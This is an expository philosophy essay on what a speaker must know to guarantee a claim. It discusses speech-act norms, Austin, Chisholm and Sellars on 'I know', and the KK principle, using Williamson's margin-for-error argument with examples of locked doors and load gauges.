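# What a safety guarantee requires its maker to know

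## What guessing, asserting and guaranteeing are

A person who says "the door is locked" may be guessing, asserting or guaranteeing that it is. These differ in how much responsibility the speaker takes for the claim's being true, and many philosophers think that the more responsibility a speaker takes, the stronger the grounds they need. A guess needs almost no grounds. An assertion needs strong ones (knowledge, on the most popular view), and a guarantee seems to need grounds at least as strong, perhaps stronger. These requirements are studied in the philosophy of language and in epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence, and they matter to anyone whose word other people will rely on.

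Suppose the family goes away for a week relying only on the speaker's word, but the door is open and burglars empty the house. If the speaker had said "no idea, but I'll guess it's locked", the others would have little to complain about. John Turri, in *Promises to keep*, uses the term "pure blind guess" for a guess made when the speaker's evidence favours none of the options, and thinks it would be out of line to trust someone less afterwards because such a guess proved false. If the speaker had asserted that the door was locked, the others might ask how the speaker could have said such a thing, and might discount the speaker's word next time. A guarantor loses more credibility than an asserter, and the hearers may fairly hold the guarantor to stricter account. Someone who acts on a guarantee is doing what the guarantor invited them to do, whereas someone who acts on a blind guess knows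 they are gambling. Turri bases this ordering on how the three acts feel to a speaker and on what seems fair to a hearer. That is weak evidence, though few people who have had to give a guarantee would dispute the ordering.

### Speech acts

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as asking, apologising, promising or asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* starts with a rough test of whether a person can do the thing by saying that they are doing it. Saying "I promise to lock the door" makes a promise, but saying "I hereby persuade you that the door is locked" doesn't persuade anyone, so persuading is not a speech act. Whispering passes this test even though a person can whisper nonsense syllables, so the encyclopedia adds that the speaker must mean something by the act and openly take on a commitment. Persuading and reassuring are effects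 that speech acts may or may not have. A husband who guarantees that the door is locked has given a guarantee even if his wife remains just as worried.

Philosophers also distinguish the content of an utterance from its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut, but the first is a question, the second an order and the third an assertion. Grammar helps to tell these apart, but it helps much less with guessing, asserting and guaranteeing, because a plain declarative sentence can serve for all three and the hearer has to work out the force from the setting. Turri, in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, gives the example of a witness under oath who swears that the defendant entered the building before dusk and, a minute later, merely asserts that she needs the washroom. Everybody in the courtroom easily keeps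 track of the difference.

The locked door is also Turri's example, and he gives two versions of it. In the first, a family walks to a mailbox within sight of the house. The wife asks whether the door is locked, and the husband says yes, he remembers turning the key and feeling it click. She points out that he sometimes makes mistakes, and he repeats, "It's locked." In the second, they are leaving for a week's holiday after a string of burglaries nearby. She reminds him of the burglaries, adds that the bolt occasionally clicks without locking, and asks again. He says that he thinks it's locked but had better go back and check. Turri holds that repeating "It's locked" at that point would have guaranteed it, because with so much at stake she had asked him to stand by his words. Some philosophers instead explain his retreat by saying that once the stakes have gone up, it is no longer true to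 say that he knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes asserting, conjecturing and guessing by what a hearer may demand. Someone who asserts something owes an answer to "How do you know?" and must retract the claim if they have no adequate answer. Someone who conjectures owes some reason but not a full justification, and someone who guesses doesn't owe any reason. All three are right or wrong depending on whether what was said is true. The survey *Norms of Speech Acts* reports that Rhys McKinnon sees no good reason to divide this range into separate acts and counts everything from a guess to a guarantee as assertion. Turri replies to this sort of objection that even if we call guaranteeing "emphatic assertion", the emphatic kind still stakes more of the speaker's credibility and requires better grounds. The reply seems fair, since the question of what a heavier commitment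 requires comes up however we count the acts.

### Epistemic norms

A speaker's epistemic standing on a claim is how well placed they are with respect to it, given their evidence and knowledge. Someone who saw the door being bolted has better standing on whether it is locked than a neighbour who knows only that the family usually locks up. An epistemic norm is a rule about what standing a speaker needs in order to perform a speech act properly. The best known is the knowledge norm of assertion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* states it as the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. This forbids asserting without knowledge but does not oblige people to assert everything they know.

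A person who breaks the knowledge norm by saying "the door is locked" without knowing it has still asserted it, much as someone who cheats at cards is still playing cards. Breaking the norm does not always deserve blame, either. Its defenders say that a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thought he knew had no permission to make the assertion, but has an excuse. Critics object that this multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper. They think the rule could instead require justified or reasonable belief, and then there would be nothing to excuse. The dispute matters for guarantees because a guarantor who took every reasonable care may still turn out to be wrong, and the owner of an empty house may not care much whether the guarantor had an excuse. Turri, in a book on the norm of assertion, also mentions a milder reading of the rule, on which asserting what one does not know is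 bad but not forbidden.

Epistemic norms are one of several kinds of rule that apply to speech. When Turri says in *Knowledge Guaranteed* that one "may" assert only what one knows, he means epistemic permission, and he adds that nothing follows about what one may do morally or prudentially. Suppose an armed man asks whether the back door is locked, and a child can escape only if the man believes it is. Falsely answering "yes" breaks the epistemic norm but may well be morally required. A householder who announces on a crowded bus that her back door is open, knowing that it is, meets the epistemic norm but acts imprudently. Legal rules are different again. A contract can make a speaker liable for a false statement however good the speaker's evidence was, and a baseless statement that happened to be true seldom has legal consequences.

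### Knowledge, evidence and defeaters

Knowledge takes more than true belief. Someone who believes that the door is locked because it is Tuesday may be right, but only by luck. For a long time, the natural fix was to define knowledge as true belief with adequate justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to that definition, and similar examples are now called Gettier cases.

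Suppose a man turns his key and feels the usual click, but the bolt has hit the metal plate and gone no further. His daughter, still indoors, happens to notice the gap and slides a second bolt across. The door is locked, and the man believes it is because he felt the click, which is what people ordinarily rely on. Yet most philosophers would deny that he knows it, because the click has nothing to do with why the door is locked. Under the knowledge norm, it is therefore improper for him to say "it's locked". Critics find the norm too strict in cases like this.

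Evidence is whatever a speaker bases a claim on. For the claim that a door is locked, it could be the memory of turning the key, the click, or the sight of the bolt in its socket. Epistemologists call evidence overdetermined when a speaker has more of it than the claim needs. For example, someone who has looked at the bolt and also tried the handle could lose either piece of evidence and still have enough.

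Evidence can also stop being enough because of what philosophers call a defeater, a consideration that undermines or outweighs the grounds for a claim. The wife's remark that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking undermines her husband's grounds, because it gives him a reason to doubt that the click he felt means much. A telephone call from a neighbour who can see the door standing open would outweigh them, because it is direct evidence that his claim is false. Further evidence can defeat a defeater in turn, for instance if the neighbour turns out to be looking at the wrong house. Some philosophers also count facts that the speaker has never come across, such as a recall notice for the lock that lies unopened in the morning's post. On that view, a speaker might have excellent evidence and no doubts, and still not know that the claim is true.

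Someone can also know a thing and know that they know it. "I know that the door is locked" is a claim about the speaker as well as the door. A small child who has just turned the key may know that the door is locked without ever having considered whether her memory or the lock is reliable. Turri adopts Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal" knowledge, which includes most of what people learn by looking and remembering, and "reflective" knowledge. Reflective knowledge requires a true belief that one's first belief amounts to knowledge, and it involves some thought about one's own abilities and how the circumstances affect them. It comes in degrees, since a person may have reflected more or less thoroughly. Philosophers still disagree on the separate question of whether anyone who knows something is thereby in a position to know that they know it.

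### Three meanings of "guarantee"

So far "guarantee" has meant vouching that something is true. In ordinary speech it can also mean promising to make something happen, or agreeing to pay if something goes wrong. A landlord vouches for a fact by saying "I guarantee the door is locked", promises to act by saying "I guarantee I'll lock it every night", and agrees to pay by saying "if anyone gets in, I'll cover your losses".

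Vouching and promising differ in where the mistake lies when words and facts don't match. In an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, a man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match what is in the cart, the list is wrong, whereas if the wife's list doesn't match, the shopping is wrong. Vouching is like the detective's list, and promising is like the wife's. Promising also covers less, because people can promise only what is in the future and under their control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone can vouch that the door was locked last night but can't promise to have locked it. People do say "I promise you it's locked", but they are vouching when they say it. Turri calls this promising *that*, as opposed to promising *to*, and treats it as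 a special kind of guarantee.

Unlike the others, a promise to pay if a product fails doesn't require believing that the product will work. A shop that offers a refund on any lock that fails may know from past sales that two in a hundred will, and have set its prices to cover the refunds. It hasn't lied to the customers whose locks fail. The shop needs the money for refunds and the intention to pay them.

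Legal documents often combine these undertakings. The U.S. Code (2023) uses the single term "written warranty" for a written statement that goods are free of defects, a written promise that they will perform to a stated level over a stated period, and an undertaking to refund, repair or replace them. A 1930 New York case, which the Michigan Law Review summarised in *Covenants--Mistake of Law--Warranty Against* (1931), concerned a lease that combined several undertakings. Dobbs let a building to a bed manufacturer after representing that manufacturing there was not illegal. The lease warranted the same thing and included his promise to make good any loss if the use proved illegal. The building code did prohibit it, and the tenant recovered its loss. Dobbs had vouched for a fact and undertaken to pay, but he had not promised to make manufacturing lawful, which was hardly in his power. Courts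 have sometimes separated these undertakings. The opinion in *Switzer v. Henking* (1908) starts from a dictionary definition of "warrant" as giving assurance that a fact exists, and treats the further promise to compensate as implied in sales of land, sales of goods and insurance contracts, but apparently not elsewhere.

The ambiguity weakens one of Turri's illustrations. He remarks that people buy a product with more confidence when the manufacturer guarantees that it will work than when the manufacturer merely says so. This is no doubt true, but a manufacturer's guarantee usually includes a refund, so buyers may only be more confident of getting their money back. The example is evidence about what a guarantor must know only to the extent that buyers take the manufacturer to be vouching for the product.

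### Two meanings of "safe"

Epistemologists use "safe" in a technical sense, for a belief that could not easily have been false. The man with the faulty bolt has an unsafe belief in this sense, because his daughter might easily have walked out without noticing the gap. Many philosophers think this explains why he lacks knowledge.

Engineers and everyone else call a system safe when it is acceptably unlikely to hurt anyone in its intended use. Whether a system is safe in this sense is independent of whether someone's belief about it is safe. If an inspector measures a deep crack in a lift cable and concludes that the lift is dangerous, her belief is safe although the lift is not. If the owner of another lift believes it is in perfect order only because he misread the date on an old certificate, and it happens to be so, the lift is safe but his belief is not. If he guaranteed the lift to his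 tenants, he would be telling them the truth, but they would still have reason to be angry if they learned why he believed it.

The owner does not know that what he says is true, so he would fall short even if he were only asserting it. A guarantor who does know is a harder case. According to Turri, the husband leaving for a week's holiday knew all along that the door was locked, but he still went back to check before he would guarantee it to his wife. If knowledge was enough for him to assert it, what more did he need to guarantee it?

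## Austin, Chisholm and Sellars on "I know" and "I guarantee", 1946 to 1975

When his wife pressed him about the door, the husband could have said "I know it's locked" instead of "I guarantee it's locked", with much the same effect. J. L. Austin, Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars each tried to explain why, and their explanations imply different requirements for a guarantor.

Austin, an Oxford philosopher who paid close attention to everyday speech, compared saying "I know" to saying "I promise". He made the comparison in "Other Minds", a paper for a 1946 symposium on how anyone can know what other people think and feel. The paper also appears in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, his sense of the difference between doing something with words and describing something seems to have come from H. A. Prichard's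 work on promises, which the two men discussed in letters.

### Austin's comparison with promising

Austin begins with what people imply when they speak plainly. Someone who says "I'll lock the door" implies that he at least hopes to and, if he was strictly brought up, that he fully intends to. Someone who says "the door is locked" implies that he at least believes it and, if strictly brought up, that he is sure of it. If he doesn't believe it, he is lying. If he believes it but isn't sure, he may be misleading, but he isn't exactly lying.

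A person who says "I promise" binds himself to others and stakes his reputation. Austin thinks that "I know" works in the same way. A person who says it gives others his word, and with it his authority for saying the same thing themselves. Neither phrase reports a higher degree of intention or certainty, because nothing ranks above fully intending or being quite sure.

If the husband says only that he is sure the door is locked, his wife must decide whether he is careful enough to be believed. If he says that he knows, she has a right to rely on it, and she insults him if she refuses. She can also tell the neighbours that she knows it, just as a shopkeeper whose supplier has promised a delivery can promise the goods to a customer. Turri points out that Austin has shifted here from giving her the right to say that the door is locked to giving her the right to say that she knows it. Turri doesn't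 think the shift matters much, but it makes a careless "I know" more dangerous, because people who pass the claim on will claim knowledge on grounds they have never examined.

Austin says that the natural challenge to "I know" is "Are you in a position to know?" To answer it, the speaker has to be more than sure. He has to show that the matter is within his cognisance, as someone who promises has to show that the thing is within his power. He doesn't have to be infallible. Austin agrees that nobody may say "I know it is so, but I may be wrong", but he takes "I may be wrong" to mean that the speaker has some concrete reason to suspect a mistake in this case. People's senses and intellects can always fail, just as machines can always break down, but good machines don't do so often. By this test, the husband should not say "I know" after his wife remarks that the bolt sometimes clicks without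 locking, but the general thought that people misremember things should not stop him.

Austin's example is a man who identifies a goldfinch by its red head. Someone who objects that plenty of other birds have red heads has found a definite gap in his evidence, but someone who says only that the bird might be stuffed has not. *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a course handout on the symposium, sums up Austin's attitude as "enough is enough".

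The same handout reads Austin as allowing people to assert things that they don't know. If that is right, he can easily explain what more a guarantor needs than an asserter. Asserting takes belief, or at most being sure, while giving one's word takes being in a position to know. Anyone who accepts the knowledge norm of assertion already requires knowledge for asserting, so they must either let the two acts share a requirement or find something stronger than knowledge for guaranteeing.

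In one respect Austin requires even less than knowledge of someone who says "I know". He says that people are often right to say they know even when they later turn out to be mistaken. He also accepts that nobody can know what isn't true, so a person could have every right to say "I know the door is locked" without knowing it. Defenders of the knowledge norm would say that person had only an excuse for saying it.

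Austin is also lenient about the future. Some philosophers argue that because we cannot foresee the future, we should hardly ever say "I know" or "I promise". Austin replies that the conditions for saying either concern the present and the past, and that the speaker need only have a belief about the future. If "figs never grow on thistles" means that none ever have and none ever will, he thinks the speaker implies that he knows the first half and merely believes the second. Someone who vouches on these terms that a lock will hold next winter need only believe that it will, though the customer probably supposes that he knows it.

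### The footnote on guarantees

Austin saw an obvious objection to his comparison of "I know" with "I promise". People say "so you didn't know" when a claim to know proves false, whereas they say "but you did promise" when someone breaks a promise. Austin calls this contrast more apparent than real. "You did promise" means that the person said "I promise", just as someone whose claim to know proved false did say "I know". And if the person who promised never intended to keep his promise, or had good reason to think he couldn't, there is a sense in which he didn't promise. Austin compares him to a bigamist, who has gone through a second wedding without contracting a second marriage.

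Austin then considers similar expressions. If someone says "I swear it" and is wrong, people will still say that he swore, just as they do with promises. If someone guarantees to protect a person from attack and lets him down, Austin thinks the victim can say "You said you guaranteed it, but you didn't guarantee it", just as with knowing. That sounds forced, because most victims would say that the man did guarantee it, and would be angry for that very reason. Austin's comparison doesn't change the fact that a person can give a guarantee that turns out to be worthless but can't have knowledge that turns out to be false.

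In a footnote to the remark about guaranteeing, Austin observes that "swear", "guarantee", "give my word" and "promise" all cover cases of knowing as well as cases of promising, which he takes as a sign that the two are analogous. He adds that the expressions differ subtly. "Know" and "promise" are in a certain sense "unlimited", while a person who swears does so upon something. A person who guarantees undertakes to take some more or less definite action to "nullify" some adverse and more or less expected circumstance if it arises.

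A guarantor of this kind has a possible failure in mind and a remedy ready for it. *Précis of Assurance* (Lawlor, 2015) gives the example of a guarantee against failures of workmanship. Lawlor contrasts it with a promise to repay a loan, to which nobody adds "unless I can't afford to", although everyone knows that borrowers sometimes can't. She takes the footnote to separate guaranteeing from both knowing and promising, and goes on to argue that giving an assurance requires conclusive reasons.

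Turri cites the same footnote for nearly the opposite purpose. He says that Austin considers "give my word" and "guarantee" interchangeable in these matters, so he sums up Austin as claiming that to say "I know" is to guarantee. Austin does list the two expressions side by side at the start of the footnote, which gives Turri some support. The rest of the footnote counts against him, because Austin explains "I know" as giving one's word and calls "know" unlimited, but gives "guarantee" a limit. If guaranteeing means undertaking to put a foreseen failure right, a person who says "I know it's locked" has not guaranteed anything, since he has offered no remedy.

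Turri's summary is fair if "guarantee" means vouching for a fact, which is how he uses the word himself. Austin did think that people vouch for things by saying "I know", but he didn't define guaranteeing that way. A guarantor in Austin's sense may expect some failures, like the shop that refunds the price of failed locks. Someone who says "I know this lock won't jam" has made no provision for failure, and on Austin's account he must have no concrete reason to expect one.

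### Chisholm on "I know" and "I want"

The best-known objection to Austin came from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm in *Theory of Knowledge* (1966), which Turri quotes at length. Chisholm calls an utterance performative in the strict sense when the speaker does the thing by saying so, as with "I promise". "I know" is not performative in this sense, because nobody comes to know anything by saying "I know it". Nor can we say "I hereby know", as we can say "I hereby promise".

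Chisholm allows that "I know" can be performative in an extended sense. Saying "I want the salt" doesn't make a diner want it, but it is usually a way of asking someone to pass it. "I'm sorry" describes a feeling and often serves as an apology. Similarly, Chisholm thinks, "I know" describes the speaker and often serves the same purpose as "I guarantee" or "I give you my word". But someone may also say it to confess or boast to a friend that he knows a secret the friend thought nobody else knew. The friend already knows the secret, so he neither needs nor wants a guarantee.

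Part of this doesn't apply to Austin, who said that people give their word by saying "I know", not that they acquire knowledge by saying it. Turri also offers a reply on Austin's behalf to the example of the secret. Performatives work only in suitable conditions, so "I promote you" does nothing for someone who isn't eligible for promotion. Austin could likewise say that a hearer who already knows the secret isn't eligible for a guarantee of it.

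Chisholm's point about description is harder to answer. Austin wrote that treating "I know" as a descriptive phrase commits "the descriptive fallacy", and that such phrases cannot strictly be lies. But if the husband says "I know it's locked" when he has no idea, he seems to have said something false about himself, whatever else he has done. *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* remarks that the descriptive fallacy "isn't much of a fallacy", which seems right. Describing is also compatible with guaranteeing. Turri finds in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* the suggestion that a person who says "I know" guarantees something by describing a state of affairs that guarantees it.

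On Chisholm's account, someone who gives a guarantee by saying "I know" describes himself as knowing, so what he says is false unless he knows. This doesn't settle whether he would need knowledge if he said "I guarantee" instead. Similarly, someone who requests the salt by saying "I want the salt" says something false if he doesn't want it, but he could say "please pass the salt" on behalf of a shy neighbour without wanting any himself. Turri thinks Chisholm's account is correct but incomplete. He suspects that guaranteeing has a closer connection to "I know" than the occasional use of those words to give a guarantee.

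### Sellars's definition

Wilfrid Sellars had the same suspicion. In "Epistemic Principles" (1975), which Turri also quotes, he agreed with Chisholm about Austin but proposed that guaranteeing is part of the meaning of "know", so that "I know that p" is essentially equivalent to "p, and I have reasons good enough to support a guarantee". The guarantee he means is saying "I guarantee" or "You can rely on my statement", so it is a matter of vouching for a claim, not promising a refund.

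Sellars gives four points in favour of the proposal, and Turri rejects them all. One is that the proposal puts a performative element into the meaning of "know" without implying that people can know things just by saying they do. Turri doubts that the meaning needs such an element. People make requests by saying "I want", yet nobody thinks that "I want the salt" means "the salt is desirable, and I desire it enough to support a request". There are also rival accounts of what people do when they say that someone knows something. John Greco holds that they credit the person with getting it right other than by luck, and Edward Craig holds that they approve the person as an informant.

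Sellars also claims that his definition fits "I know", "you know" and "he knows" alike. This seems an advantage over Austin, who considered only "I know" and "I promise" in the first person and the present tense. A neighbour who says "he knows it's locked" can hardly be making a promise on the husband's behalf. On Sellars's account, she is saying that the door is locked and that the husband's reasons would support a guarantee. Turri denies that the husband's knowledge implies that he has such reasons, especially if they are ethical reasons, as he takes Sellars to mean. A doctor may know the result of a patient's blood test and have good ethical reasons not to guarantee it to the patient's employer. But if Sellars meant only the quality of the doctor's evidence, the example does not count against his definition. Turri would have to show that a guarantee requires better evidence than knowledge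 does, which Sellars's definition denies.

Sellars observes that reasons good enough to justify a guarantee on one occasion may not be good enough on another. Applied to the locked door, his definition suggests that the husband knew it was locked when they walked to the mailbox, but that his memory of the click no longer amounted to knowledge when they were leaving for a week's holiday with burglars about. Turri replies that requests depend on context too. A good reason for asking a friend for a lift on Sunday may be a poor one on the morning of her exam, but it doesn't follow that the meaning of "I want a lift" includes anything about requests.

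The reply works against the inference, but the comparison is imperfect. "I want a lift" is still true on the morning of the exam, even if saying it would be selfish. Philosophers dispute whether "I know it's locked" is still true before the holiday. Turri grants only that saying it may become improper.

The remaining point in favour of the definition is that people rarely wonder whether they know something unless they might have to vouch for it to somebody else. This seems plainly untrue. Turri imagines living alone in the country and wondering whether to leave the furnace on while he is away for a week. He reflects that he knows the forecast is for sub-zero temperatures, and leaves it on to save the pipes. He needn't be thinking of guaranteeing the weather to anyone. Curiosity also leads people to wonder whether they know things.

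Turri has two further objections to the definition itself. He says that competent speakers don't recognise it as true, which would be surprising if it gave the meaning of an everyday word. This is a fair reason for suspicion but not a decisive one, since people use many words well without recognising a correct definition of them. He also objects that Sellars makes knowledge without reasons impossible by definition, although serious philosophers have argued that it exists. Turri thinks that if they are wrong, it isn't because they have misunderstood the word "know". Sellars might not have minded this consequence. He wrote elsewhere that to call a state knowing is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. The small child who has turned the key and never thought about her memory or the lock would be a difficult case for him.

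On Sellars's definition, the husband knows the door is locked if and only if it is locked and his reasons would support a guarantee. But the definition doesn't specify how good his reasons have to be. He can't find out by asking whether he knows, because he would first have to decide whether his reasons would support a guarantee. Turri prefers a looser connection, on which a person who says "I know" represents himself as having the authority to guarantee.

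Sellars's formula also requires only that the speaker's reasons be good enough, not that the speaker realize they are. The husband might have had good enough reasons to guarantee that the door was locked and still have gone back to check, because he couldn't tell whether they were good enough.

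## Whether someone who knows also knows that they know, 1962 to the present

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defended a principle in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) which implies that if the husband knew the door was locked, he could have found out that he knew without going back to look. Philosophers call it the KK principle, after the symbols for "knows that one knows". Its simplest form is that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. That seems too strong, since a small child who has turned the key can know that the door is locked without ever having thought about her own knowledge. Most of the debate therefore concerns a weaker form, on which anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it and need only think the matter through.

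### Hintikka's argument

Hintikka's own arguments are hard to follow, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs them from a paper he wrote in 1970. They start from a demanding concept of knowledge, on which people know something only if their evidence for it is conclusive, meaning that no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing it. If someone's evidence left open that they didn't know, further inquiry might reveal that they didn't. That would give them a reason to stop believing, since people shouldn't believe what they don't know, so their evidence wouldn't be conclusive. Anyone with conclusive evidence can therefore rule out that they don't know.

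Hintikka accepted that this supports the principle only for the demanding concept of knowledge, which may be far from the everyday one. He thought many philosophers relied on the demanding concept, and he wanted to show what was wrong with it. People with conclusive evidence have no reason to keep inquiring, but Hintikka drew on Karl Popper's view that philosophers and scientists should never try to end inquiry. A husband with conclusive evidence could ignore a neighbour who rang to say that the door was standing open, but few husbands have such evidence.

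Whether the KK principle holds for everyday knowledge depends largely on what turns a true belief into knowledge. Internalists think that people can find this out by introspection and reflection, so they tend to accept the principle. Externalists think that people may be unable to find it out this way. Reliabilists, for example, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process, and a man may reliably remember turning a key without having any idea how reliable his memory is. Externalists therefore tend to reject the principle, although some have looked for ways to keep it.

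### Knowledge in possible worlds

Hintikka also gave logicians their usual way of modelling knowledge. They call a possible world, meaning a complete way that things might be, accessible to a person if it is compatible with everything the person knows. The person knows a claim if it is true in every accessible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she can't see. For all she knows, there is also a dog there that never barks, so two worlds are accessible to her, one with the dog and one without. There is a hen in both, so she knows that there is a hen. She would hear the same clucking and know the same thing in either world, so she also knows that she knows.

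The KK principle, written Kp → KKp, holds in a model for every claim p exactly when accessibility is transitive. "Shorter than", for example, is transitive because if Ann is shorter than Bob and Bob is shorter than Carl, then Ann is shorter than Carl.

Suppose that accessibility is transitive and that someone knows p in world w. Take any world v accessible from w, and any world u accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so p is true in u. Since this holds for every u accessible from v, the person knows p in v. Since that holds for every v accessible from w, the person knows in w that they know p.

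Suppose that v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, but u is not accessible from w. Let p be true everywhere except in u. The person knows p in w but not in v. Since v is accessible from w, the person can't know in w that they know p.

Zoe either hears clucking or doesn't, so her case raises no problem. But someone judging trees by eye may be unable to tell 100 inches from 101, or 101 from 102, and still be able to tell 100 from 102. So resemblance is not always transitive. Salow's *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge* shows that this makes the KK principle fail on David Lewis's account of knowledge, which requires a knower's evidence to rule out possibilities that closely resemble the actual one.

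### Williamson's tree

Timothy Williamson used this feature of estimates to argue against the KK principle in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His Mr Magoo looks out of a window at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. He can't tell to the nearest inch, but he can see that it is much more than a few inches tall. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo’s Mistake*, set out the argument, which has six premises:

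- Height: the tree is 666 inches tall.
- Rough knowledge: Mr Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
- Factivity: whatever he knows is true.
- Closure: he knows whatever follows logically from things he knows about the tree, since he has thought it all through.
- Known margin: for every whole number i, he knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he doesn't know that it is not i inches tall.
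- KK: whatever he knows about the tree's height, he knows that he knows.

Mr Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall, so by KK he knows that he knows this. By the known margin, he also knows that he would not know this if the tree were 4 inches tall. He can infer that the tree is not 4 inches tall, so by closure he knows that too. The same steps take him from 4 inches to 5, and after 663 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and by factivity nobody can know what is false.

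Williamson has to reject at least one premise, and he chooses KK as the least plausible. He supports the known margin by pointing out that Mr Magoo cannot judge heights well enough by eye to tell that a 101-inch tree is not 100 inches tall. If Mr Magoo did believe this, he would be right partly by luck, because he could easily have believed the same of a 100-inch tree. Knowledge gained with an imprecise instrument therefore needs a margin for error, and Mr Magoo can work this out by thinking about how well he sees.

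The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald either. That puzzle relies on the vagueness of "bald", whereas Dutant notes in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* that Williamson's argument works just as well if "know" has a perfectly sharp meaning. The margin also doesn't have to be an inch. The argument works if Mr Magoo's estimates are always uncertain by more than a tenth of an inch and he knows they are uncertain by at least that much.

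### A gauge with a margin of 5

Suppose a platform can safely carry any load under 100 units, and its operator has only a gauge with a margin for error of 5 units. She can know that the load is under 100 only if it is under 95. At 96, for all she knows, it might be 101. To know that she knows, she must be able to rule out loads of 95 and over, so the load has to be under 90. Each further level of knowledge lowers the limit by another 5 units, so n levels require a load under 100 − 5n.

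With a load of 92, the operator can know that the platform is within its limit. But for all she knows the load is 96, in which case she wouldn't know it was within the limit, so she doesn't know that she knows. A load of 72 allows her five levels of knowledge but not six. Even an empty platform allows only nineteen, if she has only the gauge to go by. A finer gauge, with a margin of 1, would allow her seven levels at a load of 92.

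Dutant finds it odd that people should be able to know that they know something, and know that they know that, only up to some level. Mr Magoo surely knows that the tree is more than a thousandth of an inch tall, yet if Williamson is right, there is a limit even here. It is also hard to say how the nineteenth level would differ from the twentieth.

On the other hand, running out of levels of knowledge would help explain the paradox of the surprise examination. A teacher announces that there will be an examination next term on a day her pupils don't expect. They argue that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it by the evening before. With the last day excluded, it can't be on the day before that either, and so on back to the start of term. The argument is convincing for the last day but has become absurd by the tenth day back. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,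 each step back requires the pupils to have one more level of knowledge that the first step works, and at some point they no longer have it.

### Defences of the principle

Defenders of the KK principle don't want to deny that the tree has a height or that Mr Magoo knows roughly what it is, so most of them dispute that he knows his margin for error. Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré accept that he needs a margin but deny that he can know it. Dutant objects that Mr Magoo then couldn't know even that his estimates might be off by a tenth of an inch, which he obviously can.

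Other critics deny that knowledge needs a margin for error. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in the glass. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, though he could easily have been wrong. Williamson replies that such examples don't affect his argument about the tree, which needs only a limited claim about what Mr Magoo can know by looking. That seems right, because anyone who rejects the limited claim has to allow that Mr Magoo might see that a 99-inch tree is not 100 inches tall.

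Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, raises a more awkward objection about quantities that could not easily have been different. Suppose someone welded a load of 97 to the platform years ago. The load would still be 97 in any situation that could easily have arisen, so the operator could not easily have been wrong to believe it is under 100. Yet she can't tell 97 from 101 with her gauge. If she doesn't know that the load is under 100, the reason can't be that she might easily have been wrong.

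Sharon and Spectre accept the known margin but restrict it to what Mr Magoo knows just by looking. If he measured a 101-inch tree with a tape, he would know that it was not 100 inches tall. When he works out that the tree is not 4 inches tall, he knows this by inference as well as by looking, so he can't apply the margin again and the chain stops after one inch. Williamson could reply that the margin also covers whatever Mr Magoo infers from what he sees. Sharon and Spectre call this an artificial premise, no more plausible than the KK principle itself. But thinking about what he has seen doesn't improve Mr Magoo's eyesight, and it would be strange if it let him rule out even one more inch. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, similarly argue that Williamson treats different forms of knowledge as one. Dutant objects that this solution makes the word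 "know" ambiguous.

Other defenders of the KK principle measure the margin from the estimate instead of from the truth. If the gauge reads 92 and is never off by more than 5, the operator can know that the load is between 87 and 97. The reading is 92 in every situation she can't rule out, so she knows the same thing in each of them, and therefore also knows that she knows it. Dutant takes this idea from Joseph Halpern and adds a qualification. Suppose Mr Magoo estimates the tree at 100 inches and is never off by more than an inch, so he can know that it is not 98. If he can also be off by an inch about what his own estimate is, then for all he knows he estimated 99, and with that estimate he couldn't have ruled out 98. So he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall but doesn't know that he knows. For Dutant, whether the KK principle holds depends on how accurately people can identify their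 own estimates.

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco also reject the known margin. They treat a knower rather like a measuring instrument working under normal conditions. Roughly, the operator knows that the load is under 100 if she is in a state she would normally be in only when the load was under 100. She doesn't also have to be able to rule out that conditions are slightly less normal than they are.

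Williamson has since produced models in which the KK principle fails even though the knower is in no doubt about the reading. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* illustrates one with someone who counts 350 people in a lecture room and could easily be out by 5. If the count is exactly right, the counter knows that there are between 345 and 355 people. But if there were 355, the count would already be out by 5 and could easily have been out by 5 more, so the counter would know only that there were between 340 and 360. A person whose count is exactly right therefore knows that there are at most 355 people without knowing that they know it.

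Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, trace the disagreement to one choice, whether knowers have to allow for situations slightly less normal than the actual one. They propose that people are entitled to assume that things are not much less normal than their evidence allows. A belief that rests on this entitlement is knowledge if it is true in every situation that fits the evidence and is at least as normal as the actual one. "At least as normal as" is transitive, so the KK principle holds. If knowers also have to allow for slightly less normal situations, the principle fails. In the lecture room, Williamson's answer is that someone whose count was out by 5 has to allow that it might have been out by 6. This seems more natural, because it would be odd if a person in a room of exactly 355 could know, from a count of 350, that there were no more than 355.

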